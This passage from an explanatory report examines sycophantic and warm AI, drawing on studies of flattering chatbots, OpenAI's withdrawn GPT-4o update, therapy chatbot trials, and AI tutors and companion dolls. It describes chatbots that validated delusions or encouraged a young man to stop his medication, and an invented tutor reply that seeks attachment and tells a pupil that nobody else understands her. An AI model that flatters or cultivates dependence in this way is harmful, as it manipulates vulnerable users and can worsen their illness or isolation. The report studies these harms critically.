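Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a set of five studies with 3,075 people. The sycophantic AI supported the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side. Both had the same instructions about tone.

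In the first three studies, people said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from friends and family than from an AI. But the sycophantic AI gave them more of both than the neutral one did, and no more useful information. After one conversation with it, people expected to need slightly more effort to make someone close to them understand the same problem, and they felt less need to discuss the problem further.

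The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, meaning it questioned their views. A fourth group had no AI. People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI, a small difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The sycophantic AI's users did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no better or worse.

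These people saw others as much as before but enjoyed it a little less, so this harm differs from displacement. The researchers think that an AI which understands people without any effort from them makes friends and family seem worse by comparison. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by an average of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. This gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But people who were already unhappy with their friends might also have felt less understood by them, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

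The researchers tested one alternative explanation, that the sycophantic AI turns people against whoever they are in conflict with. In an additional study of 1,099 people, those who used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral AI. This result also strengthens the suspicion that the critical AI produced part of the effect in the *Science* study.

The group without an AI did not fill in the weekly surveys, so the trial cannot show whether a sycophantic AI leaves people less satisfied than no AI at all. It also cannot show whether a warm but honest AI would have the same effect. The researchers had a second model remove affirming language from the neutral AI's replies, which may have removed some of the kindness too.

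In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, without being told which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

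This weakens ITIF's argument that sycophancy is acceptable because users prefer it. Users seem to prefer the feeling rather than the advice. It also suggests that many users would choose the flattering personality from a menu. Still, each conversation lasted only three exchanges, and almost half the participants chose a different AI.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update and developers' rules

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more flattering when it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

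Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

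OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI still calls the document its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The version published in February 2025 also made "warm, empathetic, and helpful" the default style. Anthropic has similarly written that it wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher note.

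Such rules help users only if developers train and test for them. More than a year after the withdrawn update, GPT-6-Astra was still sycophantic in 27% of the scenarios Pulipaka and colleagues tested. Balanced instructions reduced that to 8%, so developers could probably reduce sycophancy without retraining their models.

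## When is warm AI appropriate in mental health care?

Warm AI can help adults with mild or moderate depression for at least a few weeks, especially if they would otherwise get no treatment. Researchers know much less about whether it makes patients dependent, because the main trials have hardly studied this. For people who are delusional, manic or compulsively seeking reassurance, a comforting reply can make the illness worse.

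### What warmth does in therapy

Psychologists call the working relationship between a therapist and a patient the *therapeutic alliance*. It consists of a bond of trust, agreement on the goals of treatment, and agreement on the tasks for reaching them. Patients who report a stronger alliance tend to improve more, though improvement probably also strengthens the alliance. Warmth helps build the bond, which helps people do difficult things. A woman who has avoided buses for a year because of panic attacks is more likely to board one if she trusts the person who suggests it.

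Therapy could easily foster dependency, since it offers an unhappy person an hour of undivided attention every week, but several ordinary features make this less likely. Therapist and patient work towards a goal, such as taking the bus to work. They meet at fixed times and do not become friends. The therapist discusses cases with a supervisor, who may notice that a patient has stopped making progress. Therapist and patient also expect treatment to end, and they use the last sessions to plan how the patient will manage alone.

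Good therapists also disagree with their patients. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026), a review of generative AI in mental health, calls these disagreements "calibrated mismatches". A therapist might accept that a man feels rejected by his colleagues, then ask what else their silence could mean.

These safeguards sometimes fail, and a therapist in private practice earns more from a patient who never leaves. But keeping a patient for years without benefit violates the norms of the profession, while a subscription app that retains such a customer is succeeding as a business.

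A chatbot can copy some of these features. It can ask for a goal at the start and limit sessions to half an hour. The results on sycophancy showed that developers can also get a model to disagree kindly much more often than it does by default. Supervision is harder to copy because it requires paid staff. A planned ending would be easy to program, but developers tend to treat unlimited access as an advantage. In the best-known trial, participants could keep using the chatbot, Therabot, after the four weeks of treatment ended.

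Whether warmth is appropriate also depends on what a warm chatbot encourages people to do. Wang (2026), in *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, had 380 adults in China discuss a recent upsetting event with one of two chatbots. Both chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings. One then helped the person see the event differently and choose a way of coping. The other soothed them, stressed that it would remain available and encouraged them to come back.

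The two chatbots relieved distress about equally. But people who had talked to the soothing one felt more strongly that they would need the AI to feel better next time, by about one point on a seven-point scale. People who had talked to the other chatbot recovered slightly better from a second upsetting task, which they did without AI. The difference in how much people felt they would need the AI is unsurprising, since the soothing chatbot had just invited them to return. Intentions after three exchanges are also not the same as dependency. Still, the experiment shows that a chatbot can encourage people to cope without it and comfort them about as well as a soothing one does.

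### What the trials found

Three randomised trials give a fair picture of what therapy chatbots can do:

- Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy.
- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, an app that asks what a person wants to change and looks for a small first step.
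- McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared an app called Limbic Care with a digital workbook that taught the same exercises.

All three measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often people have had nine symptoms, such as low mood or poor sleep, in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27. The Therabot figures are from the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of that trial.

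| | Therabot | ChatMind | Limbic Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults analysed | 210 with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | 147 not in psychiatric treatment | 531 with raised anxiety or depression scores |
| Treatment | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Comparison | Waiting list | ChatGPT, or questionnaires only | Digital workbook |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score | 6.1 points, against 2.6 | 2.7 points more than with questionnaires only (ChatGPT: 2.5 more) | 2.7 points in both groups |
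| Dropout | 7 people in 8 weeks | 37% or 52% (the paper gives both) | 17% in both groups |
| Safety | Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns | No incidents reported | 37% reported a new health problem, against 38% |

Therabot's result is the most impressive. Its users' scores fell by an average of more than five points, the drop that Heinz and colleagues consider clinically meaningful. Their anxiety and worries about weight also improved by about 0.8 standard deviations more than the control group's, a large effect.

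But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing yet, while Therabot's users received daily prompts and knew they were in treatment. About a quarter of the participants were already receiving other treatment. The trial's leaders were also testing their own product, which Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* calls "their Therabot software".

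The ChatMind trial is weaker. Of 185 people who signed up, 147 completed the first questionnaire, and between a third and a half of those did not finish. The app's 2.7-point advantage was smaller than the roughly 3.3 points a patient would be likely to notice. It was only just statistically significant, even with a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach. Anxiety, general wellbeing and a second measure of depression did not clearly improve. Kuta and colleagues recruited some participants through another app from ChatMind's parent company, so people who already liked such products may have been overrepresented.

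ChatGPT did about as well as the purpose-built therapy app, and more people completed all nine sessions with it (62%, against 39%). The trial had so few participants that either product could be moderately better, but it gives no reason to think that a chatbot has to be sold as therapy to work as well as a therapy app.

The Limbic trial is the best test of whether conversation adds anything to the exercises. People opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes in it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the workbook. Depression improved by the same amount in both groups. Anxiety improved slightly less in the app group, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

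Almost four times as much use brought no extra relief here, although some psychologists hope that responsive chatbots will help more people by keeping them in treatment. There is also no sign of compulsive use, since an hour over six weeks is about ten minutes a week.

How people used the app may have mattered more than how long they spent on it. Those who completed more of its structured sessions had larger falls in anxiety, while the number of messages they sent in its open-ended emotional support chat made no clear difference. But people chose which features to use, and those who picked structured sessions may have been more motivated. Limbic staff were among the researchers, and the company also wrote the workbook. These ties could have biased the comparison in the app's favour, which makes the lack of any advantage in symptoms more convincing.

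Analyses that combine many trials also find modest benefits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten studies of depression and found an improvement of 0.40 standard deviations. It found no effect on anxiety across eight studies. An earlier analysis of 18 trials, summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, found a smaller improvement in depression (0.26) and a slight one in anxiety (0.19).

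None of this shows whether patients became dependent. Neither Kuta and colleagues nor McFadyen and colleagues measured dependency, and the outcomes National Elf Service lists for Therabot are symptoms, alliance, satisfaction and engagement. Therabot's users reported an alliance comparable to the one outpatients report with human therapists. This is encouraging if the bond helps them recover, but a dependent user might give the same answers.

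Participants in the Limbic trial were asked every week about new health problems, but someone who had begun to consult the app before every decision might not consider that a health problem. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* did ask about dependency, and found no more of it after friendly AI conversations than after journaling. That experiment had only about 50 participants and did not test therapy.

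### Handling a crisis

When a patient talks about suicide, a therapist can ask whether the patient has a plan, call a relative or arrange emergency care. A chatbot on its own can do little more than urge the patient to call a helpline, so some developers use software that monitors conversations for signs of danger and alerts a clinician.

Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Spring Health, their employer, in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*. During a two-week pilot, 10 of 125 users triggered an alert, and a clinician read each flagged conversation within two hours. Five alerts were for possible self-harm. The messages were about things like fear of dying during a panic attack or feeling like a burden, and the clinicians did not need to phone anyone.

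The pilot shows that the procedure is workable for a small group, but not that it would detect a suicidal user. The researchers excluded anyone who had thought about suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, and they report no real emergency during the pilot. The procedure would also be hard to scale, because a million users triggering alerts at the same rate would leave clinicians with 80,000 conversations to read in two weeks.

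Therabot's patients were more seriously ill, and staff read all of its replies after it had sent them. Besides intervening 15 times over safety, they contacted participants 13 times to correct something inappropriate the chatbot had written. Therabot achieved its good results with staff checking its work, so the trial does not show how patients would have fared without those checks. The Limbic trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, so it also provides little evidence about those in most danger.

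Even a good detection system may catch a crisis too late if it looks for a single alarming message. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that some users drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, during which they may sleep less, see fewer people and think about little but the chatbot. A therapist who saw the patient weekly would have some chance of noticing these changes.

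### When validation does harm

Validating a feeling is usually safe, but validating a belief is more dangerous. If a man writes that his neighbours are spying on him through the walls, a chatbot can reply that this must be frightening without agreeing that it is happening. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who says chatbots have "an inherent tendency to validate the user's beliefs". He thinks this can strengthen paranoia or delusions of grandeur.

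*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises several published cases. A 26-year-old woman came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative after two nearly sleepless nights of talking to GPT-4o, which told her "you're not crazy". She needed hospital treatment. A 19-year-old man with psychosis confided for hours a day in a chatbot he called Noah, which supported his fear that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to stop taking his medication. His doctors at first thought the drugs did not work on him. He improved after they switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness and helped him rebuild contact with other people.

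In mania, people may feel brilliant, sleep very little and make reckless plans. Encouragement that would help a depressed person start a business could lead a manic person to spend their savings on one. A friend would probably get worried, or at least need to sleep, but a chatbot will keep discussing the plan through the night, and lost sleep can make mania worse.

A chatbot can harm someone who compulsively seeks reassurance even when its answers are accurate. For example, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder might fear that she has left the gas on. If she describes how she checked it and the chatbot kindly and correctly tells her that it is almost certainly off, her anxiety drops. That relief rewards her for asking, so she asks again when the doubt returns.

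The usual treatment helps people tolerate the doubt without checking or asking for reassurance. A friend who had answered the same question nine times would probably object, but a chatbot can keep answering all night, which prolongs the cycle of doubt and reassurance. Training the chatbot to be less sycophantic would not help, since it has not flattered the user or told her anything false. It would need to recognise the pattern and gently decline to answer again.

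### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how common these harms are. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analysed 71 news articles about 36 cases, some of which have led to wrongful-death suits. Of the 61 articles that gave enough detail, 35 reported a suicide. Nineteen of 21 articles about minors reported a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults.

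These figures count articles rather than people, so they do not show that chatbots are deadlier for teenagers. A death that ten newspapers covered could count ten times, and editors are more likely to report a child's suicide than an adult's milder distress. The articles relied mostly on chat logs or screenshots and rarely on police or medical records. No one knows how many similar users came to no harm. The review is mainly useful for identifying warning signs, such as heavy daily use by someone who is already vulnerable.

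Medical records are a better source, though still limited. The Aarhus University researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but the true number could be much higher, because the search could find only cases that staff had written down.

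Illness may also increase chatbot use. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of Korean psychiatrists, one psychiatrist reported that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several contributing factors and not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that "AI-associated psychosis" describes such cases and is not a recognised diagnosis.

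Caution is still reasonable before the cause is settled. The case reports describe the same plausible mechanism, experiments have shown that chatbots often endorse mistaken beliefs, and asking a patient about chatbot use takes a psychiatrist very little effort.

### What the law allows

At least eight US states have passed laws specifically about mental health chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Nevada, Utah and Illinois were first, followed by Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont.

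The first three states to regulate AI in mental health care took different approaches in 2025. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for tasks like scheduling and notes but not to conduct therapeutic conversations. Nevada forbids companies to offer AI programmed to provide mental health care, or to claim that their AI can provide it. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts advertising and the sale of users' data.

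Several of the newer laws on companion chatbots require a procedure for users in crisis and prohibit bots from posing as mental health professionals. Colorado's law also prohibits them from posing as other professionals, including dietitians and lawyers. Connecticut's law, with narrow exceptions, bars companies from offering minors a companion bot that could foreseeably provide mental health services.

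A ban on AI claiming false credentials is easy to defend, because someone who believes she is already seeing a therapist may not look for one, and no honest company needs to make that claim. A ban on AI therapy is harder to justify. It keeps out untested apps, but it would also seem to keep out a well-tested app that patients used without a therapist. It may also not cover people who use general-purpose assistants as therapists, since companies do not sell these as therapy.

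Medical-device regulators also rely heavily on what a company says its product is for. In the United States, software intended to treat depression generally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that it is safe and effective. General wellness software mostly avoids this scrutiny. Britain's regulator also starts from a product's intended purpose.

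The FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health when it consulted outside advisers on the subject in November 2025. Woebot Health had tested a generative version of its therapy chatbot two years earlier, but *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* states that this version had no FDA clearance and was not available for general use.

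A company can therefore face much lighter regulation by describing its product as a wellness tool. Spring Health calls its product a "mental wellness chatbot" and instructs it not to diagnose, yet Graupensperger and colleagues recruited people with symptoms of anxiety or depression and measured whether those symptoms improved. A rule based on what users are likely to do with a product would be harder to avoid, but it would also have to cover general-purpose assistants.

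### Where the evidence favours warm support

The case for a warm chatbot depends on what the patient would get without it. For depression, a chatbot seems better than a waiting list. The Limbic app was no better than a good workbook at relieving symptoms, but people were more willing to use it.

Human therapy has the advantage where it is available. Cavalera and colleagues describe a trial of 104 women with anxiety disorders in conflict zones, who were treated by either a therapist or a chatbot. Both groups improved, but therapists reduced anxiety more. However, the women with therapists had three hour-long sessions a week, which few health services could provide.

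A chatbot may be most useful if it leads to human care. Cavalera and colleagues describe another trial, with 60 participants, in which 93% of those given a chatbot entered treatment within three months, compared with 70% of the control group. In the Limbic trial, people in both groups became more willing to see a therapist, so a chatbot may not be necessary for this. But neither result suggests that using a chatbot put people off treatment.

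Most of the evidence is about adults whose symptoms did not put them in immediate danger. It does not justify offering these products to teenagers, who were not in the three main trials, or leaving people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to use them unsupervised. Østergaard considers chatbots risky for people with either disorder.

A complete ban for psychiatric patients would also have drawbacks. One of the Korean psychiatrists had a patient who had rarely shared their thoughts with anyone but became more open in treatment after practising with a chatbot. A clinician who knew about the chatbot could encourage that use and watch for signs of relapse.

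A health service could offer a warm chatbot to someone facing a three-month wait for treatment. The patient would have a fixed number of sessions, exercises to do between them, and a clinician who reads any alerts. The chatbot would help the patient to cope without it, and would stop when therapy began. Each part is feasible, but the main trials did not test whether patients would give up the chatbot willingly or stay well afterwards.

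## When is warm AI appropriate in schools and tutoring?

An AI tutor can reasonably be warm if it encourages pupils about their work and helps them less as they improve. Encouragement often makes studying less frustrating, but there is little evidence that it raises scores by itself. Researchers know even less about whether it makes pupils emotionally dependent, because most experiments on sociable tutoring software last an hour or less.

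### What encouragement does for learning

Pupils get a lot wrong while they learn, and a discouraged pupil may stop trying. Whether praise helps depends partly on what the teacher praises. *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that praise for how a pupil worked is more effective than praise for being smart or getting full marks. A likely reason is that pupils can act on it. A boy who hears that drawing a diagram helped him can draw another next time. If he hears only that he is clever, he has nothing new to try when he can't solve a problem, and he may decide that he was never clever.

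*Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) reports that praise can lower students' motivation and their view of their own ability, mainly when teachers praise personal traits. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) quotes the objection that praise "too often deflects attention from the task", but cites research in which students still wanted praise.

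Learners often benefit from correcting their own mistakes. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested this with 400 adults who were learning to write equations for fencing problems. Some chatted with an AI tutor that asked leading questions after each error. Others saw the right answer, with or without an explanation.

People who used the tutor corrected 64% of their errors during the chat and found the session less frustrating than people who read explanations. They also scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on test questions like the ones they had practised, but they had practised for almost twice as long, which may explain some of the gain. They did no better on other kinds of question.

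Good teachers also withdraw help as a pupil improves, so that the pupil can eventually do the work alone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that only coached them avoided this harm. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial with 257 beginner programmers in which AI feedback on errors reduced confusion and frustration, but almost all the benefits disappeared when the feedback stopped.

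Ordinary chatbots rarely withhold explanations or answers. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 replies that an AI gave to 203 students on a university course. More than 95% either explained the material or solved the problem outright.

### A discouraged pupil

Suppose a 12-year-old is solving 3(x + 2) = 21. She multiplies out the bracket as 3x + 2, gets the wrong answer and types, "Wrong again. I'm just thick." The table shows how two invented tutors might handle the rest of the session.

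| Moment | Good encouragement | Bid for attachment |
|---|---|---|
| She calls herself thick | "Brackets catch a lot of people out, and one wrong line doesn't make you thick. Your 3x is right. The 3 multiplies the 2 as well, so what should that part be?" | "It breaks my heart when you say that. You're the cleverest person I know. The answer is 5, so let's forget about it." |
| She starts another problem | "Try 4(x + 3) = 32 without a hint this time. Ask if you get stuck." | "Let's do this one together too. You'll never have to struggle alone again." |
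| She has to leave | "You solved the last one by yourself. Show Mrs Osei how you checked the bracket." | "Already? I'll miss you. Nobody at school gets you like I do." |

When a student insults herself over a maths problem, an encouraging AI tutor responds to the insult first, then returns to the maths. It praises a step she got right and gives her less help with the next problem. This order has some experimental support. Nouwen, Sturm and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic relationships with Social Pedagogical Agents in education*, review a study in which software calmed fearful learners better when it acknowledged their fear and then tried to change it. Merely mirroring the fear could prolong it.

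Suppose a student makes a mistake multiplying out a bracket. An AI tutor that encourages her to become attached to it claims feelings it does not have, tells her that nobody at school understands her, and takes away her chance to correct the mistake. By the end of the session she still can't multiply out a bracket, so she needs the tutor again the next day.

### Few trials isolate warmth

Most trials compare whole products, so they can't show what a friendly tone contributed. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which 165 pupils at five British secondary schools received maths help by text. Pupils whose tutor used AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with a human tutor alone. But Oreopoulos and Low note that an expert checked the AI's messages before sending them and that the pupils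 were told their tutor was human, so none of them knowingly received encouragement from a machine.

The tutor in the fencing experiment said things like "Spot on!", while the comparison groups had no conversation. People who corrected more of their errors with the tutor's help were also less frustrated, which suggests succeeding mattered at least as much as the praise. This is only a correlation, and people who found the problems easier may have both corrected more errors and enjoyed themselves more.

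*An AI chatbot's feedback style can alter your brain activity during learning* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment in which 93 college students learned about the heart and blood vessels from a chatbot. One group got encouragement, another got questions about how well they understood the material, and a third got the same neutral message every time. Encouragement and questions both helped students remember facts, but only questions helped them apply what they had learned. The neutral message suggested taking a break no matter what the student had said, so even the memory benefit may come from getting a relevant reply.

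*The interaction effect of pedagogical agent and emotional feedback on effective learning* found that emotional feedback made no significant difference to test scores overall. Among students who saw no on-screen character, those who got emotional feedback were somewhat worse at applying their knowledge, but this was one of several comparisons and could be due to chance.

Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, examined 1,718 moments when university students seemed confused. Students were more likely to show understanding in their next message if the AI had given an example or comparison, but encouragement made no detectable difference. The AI rarely encouraged anyone, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Sharmin and colleagues also describe research in which praise, encouragement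 and emojis made students less angry and less demotivated without necessarily improving their work.

Nouwen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 29 studies. Empathy mainly affects motivation and mood, and it improves learning most clearly when the teaching is also good. In one study, immediate sympathy led students to spend longer on the task, and their quiz scores rose.

Praise may also mean less when it comes from a machine. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 computing students two tutoring sessions by text and told them that one tutor was human and the other an AI. In fact, the same person wrote the replies in both. Some students doubted that the AI could care about them or found its praise artificial. Others felt less pressure with it, because they worried less about making mistakes or asking too many questions. None of the differences in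 questionnaire scores was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people.

### Pupils often ignore AI tutors

Schools have had trouble getting pupils to use AI tutors. Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving answers, during extra maths sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the gain expected from the same practice website without AI. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

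These pupils were in little danger of becoming attached to Khanmigo, though attempts to get them to use it more may create that danger. Khan Academy has since made the tutor open automatically, which is a reasonable way to reach pupils who avoid asking for help. But a company that judged its tutor by the number of messages pupils sent would also benefit from making them feel guilty about leaving. More use does not guarantee more learning, either. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of a reading program in American elementary schools, in which human tutors got pupils to use the program more without improving their reading.

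### Chatbots for student wellbeing

The Pew survey showed that some teenagers already turn to chatbots for emotional support. A university or school could offer a separate chatbot for this, with links to its counsellors. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this approach at a Swiss university. Counsellors offered the app to 100 students, of whom 42 completed the first survey and 20 used the chatbot enough for the researchers to analyse. Only six completed the follow-up survey. If the chatbot detected suicidal thoughts, it stopped generating replies and showed an emergency message that counsellors had helped to write.

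This feasibility study was meant to find out whether students would use the Safespace app and what got in the way. It can't show whether the app improved anyone's mental health or made anyone dependent. The researchers excluded students at high risk, the participants were 24 years old on average, and at least one author is affiliated with the company behind the app.

The study shows how such a chatbot might fit alongside human care. Students valued it for reflecting between counselling sessions, and they used it most early in the morning and late at night, when counsellors and friends may be unavailable. Late-night use could mean that the app was filling a gap or that it was keeping a student awake. A counsellor who saw the student every week would be better able to tell which.

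### England's standards for school AI

England has some of the most detailed guidance on this subject. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards for companies that supply schools and colleges. The department updated the standards in January 2026 to cover emotional development and manipulation. Davies (2026) writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the changes reflect what students said in a consultation.

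The standards tell suppliers to avoid:

- products that imply emotions, consciousness or personhood, including through names, avatars or statements such as "I think", except in short role plays with a teaching purpose
- attempts to build personal relationships with pupils or to draw out their feelings
- remarks that could isolate a pupil, such as "No one else will understand"
- flattery, guilt and fear as ways to motivate pupils
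- designs that prolong use, such as changing the replies when a pupil tries to leave

They also cover help with schoolwork. A product should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should set time limits that pupils can't bypass and report to teachers how long each pupil uses it. The education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, said AI "must encourage, not spoon feed", in the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*.

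Nearly everything the attachment-seeking tutor said would break these standards, but so would some harmless remarks. The tutor in the fencing experiment told one person "I see your thinking!", an I-statement that seems unlikely to make anyone dependent. A ban on "I" is easy to check, but it protects pupils much less than the rule against isolating remarks.

A harder problem is how a tutor should respond to distress. The standards call for supportive language that is "non-validating". This is sensible if it means that a tutor should not endorse a pupil's belief that she is stupid. But if it also means that a tutor should not acknowledge that she is upset, it would make the tutor cold when she needs kindness. The department is working with the University of Oxford on practical examples, according to AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*, and these should include one that clarifies "non-validating".

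### Responding to frustration without detecting emotions

Under the standards, products should look for signs of distress, including negative emotional cues in language or behaviour, sudden increases in night-time use and repeated refusals to end a session. They should direct the pupil to human help and, where necessary, alert the member of staff responsible for child protection. They can respond when a pupil writes that she can't cope, but they should not prompt pupils to talk about their feelings, for example by opening every lesson with a question about how they feel.

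The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm, but not from the meaning of what someone writes.

An AI tutor may therefore respond kindly when a pupil types "I'm just thick", but it is not allowed to use a webcam to infer from her frown that she is frustrated, even if its reply would be the same. The distinction is reasonable because people also frown when they are concentrating, a camera watches even pupils who have chosen to say nothing, and a child can't easily refuse a system that her school requires.

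The distinction is harder to apply to a tutor that listens to speech. A model that processes sound directly receives the pupil's words and tone of voice together, so its developer may struggle to prove that only the words affected the reply. Converting speech to text first would largely avoid this problem, but the tutor would then miss some pupils who say they are fine while sounding close to tears.

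A tutor can respond to ordinary frustration without detecting emotions, though. For example, it can offer a smaller step when a pupil has made the same mistake three times. The tutor in the fencing experiment offered help after every error, whatever the person's mood, and people found those sessions less frustrating.

### Duties that fit a school product

An AI tutor in a school should have a *bounded task*. It helps with fractions or an essay, ends the session when the work is done, and remembers what the pupil finds difficult but not what she said about her parents' divorce. This makes the tutor less useful to a lonely pupil, but teachers, counsellors and other pupils at the school can do more for her. The students in the British Columbia trial became less lonely only when they texted a classmate.

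The tutor therefore also needs a way to refer pupils to staff, and pupils should know this from the start. A pupil who confides in the tutor because it seems less judgemental than a teacher may feel betrayed when the teacher hears about it, and other pupils may learn to hide their distress. The English standards reduce this problem by having routine reports show how much personal information a pupil shares without directly revealing what she said. The tutor must still report a serious risk to her safety to someone who can act on it.

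A ban on *claims of friendship* has a drawback. Nouwen and colleagues cite a study in which students more readily accepted feedback, especially criticism, from software that disclosed things about itself. An AI tutor that invents a difficult childhood might therefore get a pupil to accept more corrections, but it would be deceiving a child. It can instead make criticism easier to accept by being specific about what the pupil did well.

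*Fading support* matters most for learning, and schools can check it by regularly testing pupils without the tutor. If a pupil solves more problems each month with the tutor but no more without it, the school should change how she uses it, even if she likes it. These duties should also apply to a general-purpose assistant that a school gives its pupils. They matter more where laws on companion chatbots exempt educational products.

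## When is warm AI appropriate in elder care and social services?

Warm AI is appropriate in elder care when it supplements the time people spend with carers and family, and the user can refuse it. Many older people who live alone enjoy it. But few good trials have tested whether it relieves loneliness for long, and hardly anyone has measured whether services that adopt it cut back on human visits.

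### Someone else chooses the device

Social services help people who are old, disabled, isolated or in state care, usually at public or charitable expense. A council or welfare centre often chooses the device, such as a talking doll, whereas someone who downloads Replika has chosen it and can delete it. The person who receives the device may rely on the same organisation for meals and home help, and may worry that turning it down will make her seem difficult.

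A companion device may also monitor its user. The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) describes Hyodol, a soft doll that plays the part of a grandchild, talks partly through ChatGPT and shares recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain with welfare workers. Users agree to this beforehand, but they agree to the companion and the monitoring together, and some may want the company without wanting a social worker to know that they skipped lunch.

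In elder care and social services, AI could replace paid carers as well as friends. South Korea's public care service gives low-income older people who live alone two phone calls and one home visit a week, according to *Feasibility and Preliminary Effects of a Pressure Sensor–Based Exergame*. Each caregiver works 25 hours a week and looks after up to 12 people, so a full caseload leaves about two hours a week for each person. On most days the caregiver doesn't call or visit, so a talking doll wouldn't replace any contact with them, but a service short of money could use the doll to justify cutting those two hours.

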